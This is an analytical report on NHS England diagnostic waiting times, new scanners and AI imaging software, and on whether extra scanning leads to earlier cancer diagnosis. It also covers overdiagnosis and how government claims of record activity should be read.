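Even a tool that works well for prostate scans would free only a modest amount of time nationally. Suppose it cut the reading time from 15 minutes to 12. Radiologists would have to use it on 810,000 prostate scans a year, about one in six of all NHS MRI scans, to save the 40,500 hours needed to read the extra MRI scans. That many prostate scans is implausible for a cancer with about 56,000 new cases a year in England. A tool that saved 30 seconds on every MRI scan would free slightly more time, but it would have to work for every part of the body.

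Tools that put the most worrying scans first may help patients more than these figures suggest. They do not reduce the total amount of reading, but a man with an obvious tumour could get his result days earlier. Someone with a normal scan would wait a little longer. In the census, 23% of departments using AI to prioritise images said it had also reduced their workload.

NHS England is testing a faster route to prostate cancer diagnosis in a pilot announced in October 2025. The AI tool Pi will help to interpret about 10,000 scans at up to 15 hospitals, according to Digital Health's *NHS AI trial to diagnose prostate cancer up to a month faster* (2025). Leeds Teaching Hospitals planned to try a "one-day diagnostics" service in 2026.

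Pi can mark suspicious areas within minutes, but the median wait for an MRI report is only three days, so faster reading cannot provide most of the month that the pilot is meant to save. Most of the saving would have to come from scheduling the scan, the reading and any biopsy close together. A hospital could do some of that without AI if it kept a radiologist and a biopsy slot free. If the pilot succeeds, NHS England will need to separate the effect of the software from that of the reorganised clinic.

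### What slows adoption

The NHS has already found it much easier to buy AI tools than to get them into use. In 2023 NHS England began a £21 million programme to provide AI for chest X-rays and CT scans at 66 trusts. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics in NHS services in England* (Ramsay and colleagues, 2025) reports that contracts took four to ten months longer to agree than planned. In June 2025, a year and a half after the trusts should have signed their contracts, 23 of the 66 were still not using the tools with patients.

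Busy staff had little time to help choose and test the software, and some were sceptical of it. Trusts also had to connect it to old computer systems that differed between hospitals. The work went better where trusts had dedicated project managers and could share expertise through their imaging network. Introducing AI takes up the time of the staff it is supposed to relieve, often for many months before they see any benefit.

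In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists takes a similar view of AI for breast X-rays, saying it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. For MRI, the tools may make some readings more accurate over the next few years, but there is no good evidence yet that they will let the same number of radiologists read many more scans. If NICE publishes its final guidance in early 2027, the two-year trial period will end in early 2029. By then, trusts are due to have had the chance to upgrade all their compatible MRI scanners, and radiologists will already be reading the extra scans.

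## Waiting times and earlier cancer diagnosis

At the end of June 2026, 1,924,581 people in England were waiting for one of the 15 diagnostic tests that NHS England tracks each month. Of these, 23.3% had waited six weeks or longer. The six-week standard allows no more than 1%, and the NHS last met it in November 2013. The June figure is also far above the interim limit of 5% in the NHS standard contract for 2025–26.

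| End of month | People waiting | Six weeks or longer |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Just over 1 million | About 3% |
| March 2024 | About 1.6 million | About 22% |
| March 2025 | 1,703,573 | 18.4% |
| March 2026 | 1,918,239 | 21.2% |
| April 2026 | 1,945,187 | 24.9% |
| May 2026 | 1,903,874 | 24.0% |
| June 2026 | 1,924,581 | 23.3% |

Just before the pandemic, the NHS was missing the standard by only about two percentage points. Between March 2024 and March 2026, the two dates used in the scanner count, the waiting list grew by about 300,000 people. The share of long waits fell in the first year and rose in the second, ending close to where it began.

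CT and MRI have gone in different directions over the past year:

| | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for MRI | 334,923 | 396,182 |
| Six weeks or longer for MRI | 15.6% | 22.3% |
| Waiting for CT | 180,457 | 202,521 |
| Six weeks or longer for CT | 10.9% | 9.9% |

About 88,000 people had waited six weeks or longer for an MRI scan in June 2026, compared with about 52,000 a year earlier. The number of long waits for CT hardly changed, at around 20,000. So waits have worsened most for the type of scan that the AI software speeds up. Queues have not yet shortened, though the MRI list might have grown even faster without the software.

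The new scanners cannot directly help most people on the list, because only 31% are waiting for CT or MRI. Slightly more are waiting for ultrasound.

Waits also vary widely by region. In June the share of long waits for all tests ranged from 13.3% in the North West to 31.1% in the East of England. The North West was one of the first two regions to get the MRI software, but this is unlikely to explain much of its lower share, because MRI accounts for only about a fifth of the national waiting list. Trusts have told NHS England that broken machines and staff shortages cause some of the regional differences.

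### Record activity and a record list

The Department of Health and Social Care said in its announcement that every month of 2026 so far had "set an NHS monthly record for diagnostic activity". The NHS did not beat its previous best every month, though many readers would take the statement that way. It carried out 2.62 million tests in March, 2.50 million in April, 2.52 million in May and 2.65 million in June.

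The claim makes sense only if it compares each month with the same month in earlier years. NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, also uses "record" this way, describing the September 2025 total as the highest September figure on record. From March to June 2026, each month's total was between 1.1% and 5.4% higher than a year earlier, so all four were very probably records of this kind. Such records are not hard to set when the number of tests rises almost every year. March 2026 also had one more working day than March 2025, and after adjusting for this, NHS England found that activity had fallen by 0.6%.

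The department also said that the waiting list had fallen in three of the five months since April. Figures were then available up to August, so the five months must be April to August. The list grew by about 27,000 in April, shrank by 41,000 in May and grew by 21,000 in June, so the claim is right only if it fell in both July and August. The number of months in which the list fell doesn't show how much it fell. At the end of June, it was about 6,000 longer than in March and 11% longer than a year earlier.

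The department did not mention that the list had fallen in May from a record high. In May 2026 NHS Providers' *Activity Tracker* (2026) described the March total of 1.92 million as the highest since records began, and NHS England reported in June that the list had reached 1.95 million at the end of April.

Activity and the list can both break records because the list depends on the difference between two large numbers:

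**change in the list = people added − people tested − people who leave without a test**

Suppose a hospital gets 100 MRI referrals a week, carries out 100 scans and has 400 people waiting. The next year it manages 104 scans a week, but referrals rise to 105.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals a week | 100 | 105 |
| Scans a week | 100 | 104 |
| Waiting at the end of the year | 400 | 452 |

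The hospital has done 4% more scans, and its waiting list has grown by 13%. Nationally, the NHS carried out 3.2% more tests in the year to March 2026 than in the year before, and the waiting list grew by 12.6%.

The number of MRI scans rose by 4.5%, while the waiting list grew by 18.9%, or about 63,000 people. The NHS did just over 5 million MRI scans that year, so one extra scan for every 80 it did would have kept the list level if each had gone to someone on it. But the scan totals also include emergency scans and planned follow-ups, so a hospital that scans more emergency patients may do a record number of scans without taking anyone off the list.

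On these numbers, the AI software could noticeably shorten MRI waits. The department expects a full rollout to add 162,000 scans a year, more than twice the number needed to stop last year's growth in the waiting list. However, the list grew last year even though the NHS did 214,000 more MRI scans than the year before. A full rollout would add only about nine months' worth of that increase, and trusts have until 2029 to complete it. If referrals keep rising at this rate, the NHS will need more capacity every year just to stop the list from growing.

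The monthly collection covers waits and tests but not referrals, so growth in referrals has to be inferred from those figures. Easier access to tests may cause some of that growth, as the York study of the diagnostic centres suggested. In that case, each extra scan would shorten the waiting list by less than one person on average.

### The cancer standards

People with suspected cancer usually get priority for scans, so the general waiting list is a poor guide to how long they wait. The NHS has separate standards for them, with the 28-day limit for a diagnosis or the all-clear and a 62-day limit for starting treatment if they have cancer.

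NHS Providers reported that in September 2025, 73.9% of patients were told within 28 days whether they had cancer, down from 75% a year earlier. NHS England's planning guidance set a target of 80% by March 2026.

The 62-day figure rose from 67.9% in September 2025 to 70.7% in September 2026, according to provisional figures in EconoTimes' *NHS England's 62-Day Cancer Treatment Rate Falls to 70.7%* (2026). This supports the department's statement that cancer waits are better than last year, at least for treatment. But the rate fell from 71.9% in August and is still below the 75% that the NHS was meant to reach by March 2026. Every trust is supposed to reach 80% by March 2027, which would require the national rate to rise by more than nine percentage points in six months, after rising by less than three in the past year. The full standard is 85%, which the NHS has not met since 2015.

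The 28-day figure can also hide long waits among people who have cancer, because fewer than one in ten urgent referrals lead to a cancer diagnosis. Suppose 1,000 people are referred and 70 have cancer. If 77% of those without cancer get the all-clear within 28 days, but only 33% of those with cancer get their diagnosis in that time, the hospital's overall result is 73.9%. Doubling the share of cancer patients diagnosed in time would raise that result by only about two percentage points. People with cancer wait longer because a clear scan can be enough to rule out cancer, while a suspicious one leads to a biopsy and a laboratory test.

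CT and MRI scanners also do little to help diagnose some common cancers. Doctors usually find bowel and stomach cancers by endoscopy. In the year to March 2026, the NHS carried out 4.2% fewer colonoscopies than the year before, and 4.2% fewer gastroscopies, which examine the stomach. By June, nearly a third of the people waiting for a colonoscopy had waited six weeks or longer.

### How many cancers the NHS finds early

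Doctors use stages to describe how far a cancer has spread. At stage 1 it is small and confined to the organ where it started, and at stage 4 it has reached distant parts of the body. The NHS Long Term Plan of 2019 set a goal of finding 75% of cancers at stage 1 or 2 by 2028.

NHS England put the share diagnosed early at about 59% for 13 common cancers in the year to August 2024, roughly three percentage points higher than before the pandemic. At that pace, the NHS would take well over 20 years to reach 75%. That year ended only five months after the scanner count began, so the 125 new machines can have contributed almost nothing to the improvement. In its announcement, the Department of Health and Social Care presented earlier diagnosis as the main purpose of the scanners but gave no figures on stage at diagnosis.

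Even if the share of cancers diagnosed early rises from now on, patients may not have benefited. Suppose doctors diagnose 100 cancers in a year, 56 of them early. The next year's figures are the same, except that doctors also find ten small prostate cancers that would never have caused trouble. The early share rises from 56% to 60% (66 of 110), but doctors have found no dangerous cancer sooner. Statisticians can adjust for changes in the mix of cancer types, but this does not correct for finding more harmless tumours of the same type.

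### Whether more scans lead to earlier diagnosis

An extra scan helps people with symptoms if it brings the diagnosis forward enough to change the treatment or its result. A few weeks may be enough. Timothy Hanna and colleagues combined 34 studies in *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (2020) and found that each four-week delay to surgery was associated with a 6–8% higher risk of death. The studies compared patients who happened to wait different lengths of time, so part of the difference in deaths may have other causes. They also measured the wait for treatment, so having a scan four weeks sooner would not help a patient who then waited four weeks longer for an operation.

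Patients whose symptoms are too vague for an urgent referral may be the most likely to benefit. People with obvious warning signs already get priority, while someone with a persistent but common complaint may have to wait for a routine scan. If the extra slots shorten that wait, doctors should find cancer sooner in some of these patients. But most of the extra slots will go to people who do not have cancer, including many with painful knees or backs.

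There is little direct evidence that easier access to scans changes the stage at which doctors find cancer in people with symptoms. For *The effect of direct access to CT scan in early lung cancer detection* (2015), Louise Guldbrandt and colleagues let randomly chosen Danish general practices order chest CT scans directly. The cancers found in these practices' patients were not at a significantly earlier stage than those found at other practices. The trial was fairly small and covered only lung cancer, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

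Studies of referrals are slightly more encouraging. Thomas Round and colleagues (2020) followed about 1.4 million cancer patients in England and found that those whose GP practices made more use of urgent referrals had a risk of death about 4% lower and were slightly less likely to have a late-stage cancer. Practices that refer more may be better in other ways, and an urgent referral brings a specialist appointment as well as a scan. Still, the result suggests that the GP's decision to investigate matters, and GPs may be more willing to investigate when the hospital can see the patient quickly.

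The evidence is much better for screening, in which the NHS invites people without symptoms to have a test. In the American *National Lung Screening Trial* (2011), about 53,000 current and former heavy smokers were offered three yearly screenings, by either low-dose CT or chest X-ray. The CT group had 20% fewer deaths from lung cancer, or about one death prevented for every 320 people screened. Deaths are a more reliable measure than stage or survival time. If doctors find an incurable cancer two years earlier, the patient survives two years longer after diagnosis even if they die on the same day they would have anyway.

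England now has a lung screening programme for people aged 55 to 74 who smoke or used to smoke. About three-quarters of the lung cancers it finds are at stage 1 or 2, compared with about three in ten among patients diagnosed in the usual way in 2019. Some of that gap arises because screening tends to pick up slow-growing tumours, which are detectable for longer, but the trial results show a real benefit. Of the ways to use the new CT scanners to find more cancers early, lung screening has the best evidence. But it would leave fewer slots for people on the waiting list unless the programme supplied its own scanners and staff.

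### Incidental findings and overdiagnosis

Scans often reveal something that nobody was looking for. *Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings* (2018), a research review by Jack O'Sullivan and colleagues, reported such incidental findings in more than a third of chest CT scans and 22% of brain MRI scans. Most are harmless, but the proportion that are cancerous depends on the organ. Fewer than one in 20 unexpected lumps in the brain or adrenal glands were malignant, compared with about a quarter of those in the kidney.

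If the rate of incidental findings in brain MRI applied to all 162,000 extra MRI scans, they would produce about 36,000 such findings a year. A few would be dangerous cancers found early. Many other patients would have nothing wrong but would need another scan to make sure, which would put them back on the waiting list.

Overdiagnosis differs from a false alarm in that the patient has a real cancer, but one that would never have caused symptoms or death. Doctors usually cannot tell which cancers these are, so they may operate on people who do not benefit. Gilbert Welch and colleagues compared regions of the United States in *Regional Variation of Computed Tomographic Imaging in the United States and the Risk of Nephrectomy* (2018). For every additional 1,000 older people who had a CT scan of the chest or abdomen, surgeons removed about four more kidneys. Some of those operations may have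 saved lives, but the pattern suggests that many of the tumours were found only because a scan for something else included the kidney.

Overdiagnosis is hard to measure, and estimates change as researchers follow patients for longer. In the American lung screening trial, an early analysis suggested that about 18% of the cancers found by CT were overdiagnosed. After several more years of follow-up, the estimate fell to about 3%, because many of the cancers not yet diagnosed in the X-ray group had by then appeared.

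More scanning can also reduce overdiagnosis if doctors use it to decide who needs a more invasive test. Veeru Kasivisvanathan and colleagues tested this in the PRECISION trial (2018), in which 500 men with suspected prostate cancer had either a standard biopsy or an initial MRI scan. In the MRI group, doctors took samples only from suspicious areas, and men with a clear scan had no biopsy.

| | MRI first | Standard biopsy |
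|---|---|---|
| Serious cancer found | 38% | 26% |
| Low-risk cancer found | 9% | 22% |
| No biopsy needed | 28% | – |

MRI found more of the cancers that needed treatment and fewer of those that probably did not. This is good evidence for the way the NHS already uses MRI in men with suspected prostate cancer. It is much less informative about the value of scanning people whose symptoms give little reason to suspect cancer, because a larger share of what doctors find in them is incidental.

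### How outsiders judge the government's progress

The government bases its case on increased NHS activity. It counted a record 29 million diagnostic tests in 2025. The Department of Health and Social Care says the list for planned treatment has fallen by more than 250,000 since July 2024. Smyth, the health minister, described the scanner programme as a response to "record demand".

That argument is reasonable, because the diagnostic list would almost certainly be longer without the extra capacity. If the NHS had done 1% fewer tests in the year to March 2026, or about 300,000 fewer, and all of those had been for people on the list, the list would have grown by more than 500,000 instead of 215,000. The government also met one of its interim targets for planned treatment. In March 2026, 65.3% of patients had been waiting less than 18 weeks, enough to meet that year's planning guidance.

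The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) describes NHS performance as having "stabilised" under Labour. But the independent think tank expects the government to miss all its goals for the service because it is making competing demands on the NHS.

*Two years down, three to go* (2026), by the Health Foundation, a think tank, examines the pledge to treat 92% of patients within 18 weeks by July 2029. If recent trends continue, treating that share will take 35 weeks, almost twice as long as promised, according to Kirby (2026) in *NHS likely to fall 'a long way short' of waiting times target*. The Health Foundation accepts that waits have improved since Labour took office, but points to rising referrals for treatment, which now number 21.7 million a year, mainly from GPs.

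Waits for diagnostic tests contribute to this problem. The NHS introduced the six-week limit in 2008 as a step towards the 18-week limit, because doctors often cannot decide on treatment until they have a test result. A patient who waits six weeks for an MRI scan has used a third of the 18 weeks before anyone reads the scan.

John Lister of The Lowdown is more critical of how NHS England presents its results. On 12 November 2026, nine days after the scanner announcement, NHS England's communications team praised hospitals' improved performance on social media. Lister (2026), in *Latest NHS England PR spin misfires as resources fall short of demand*, called the improvement "very small" and visible only "from certain angles". The Lowdown is a campaigning site, so it has its own reason to stress the shortfall. But the scanner announcement is open to a similar complaint, because the department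 reported the number of months in which the diagnostic list had fallen, but not that nearly two million people were on it or that almost a quarter of them had waited six weeks or longer.
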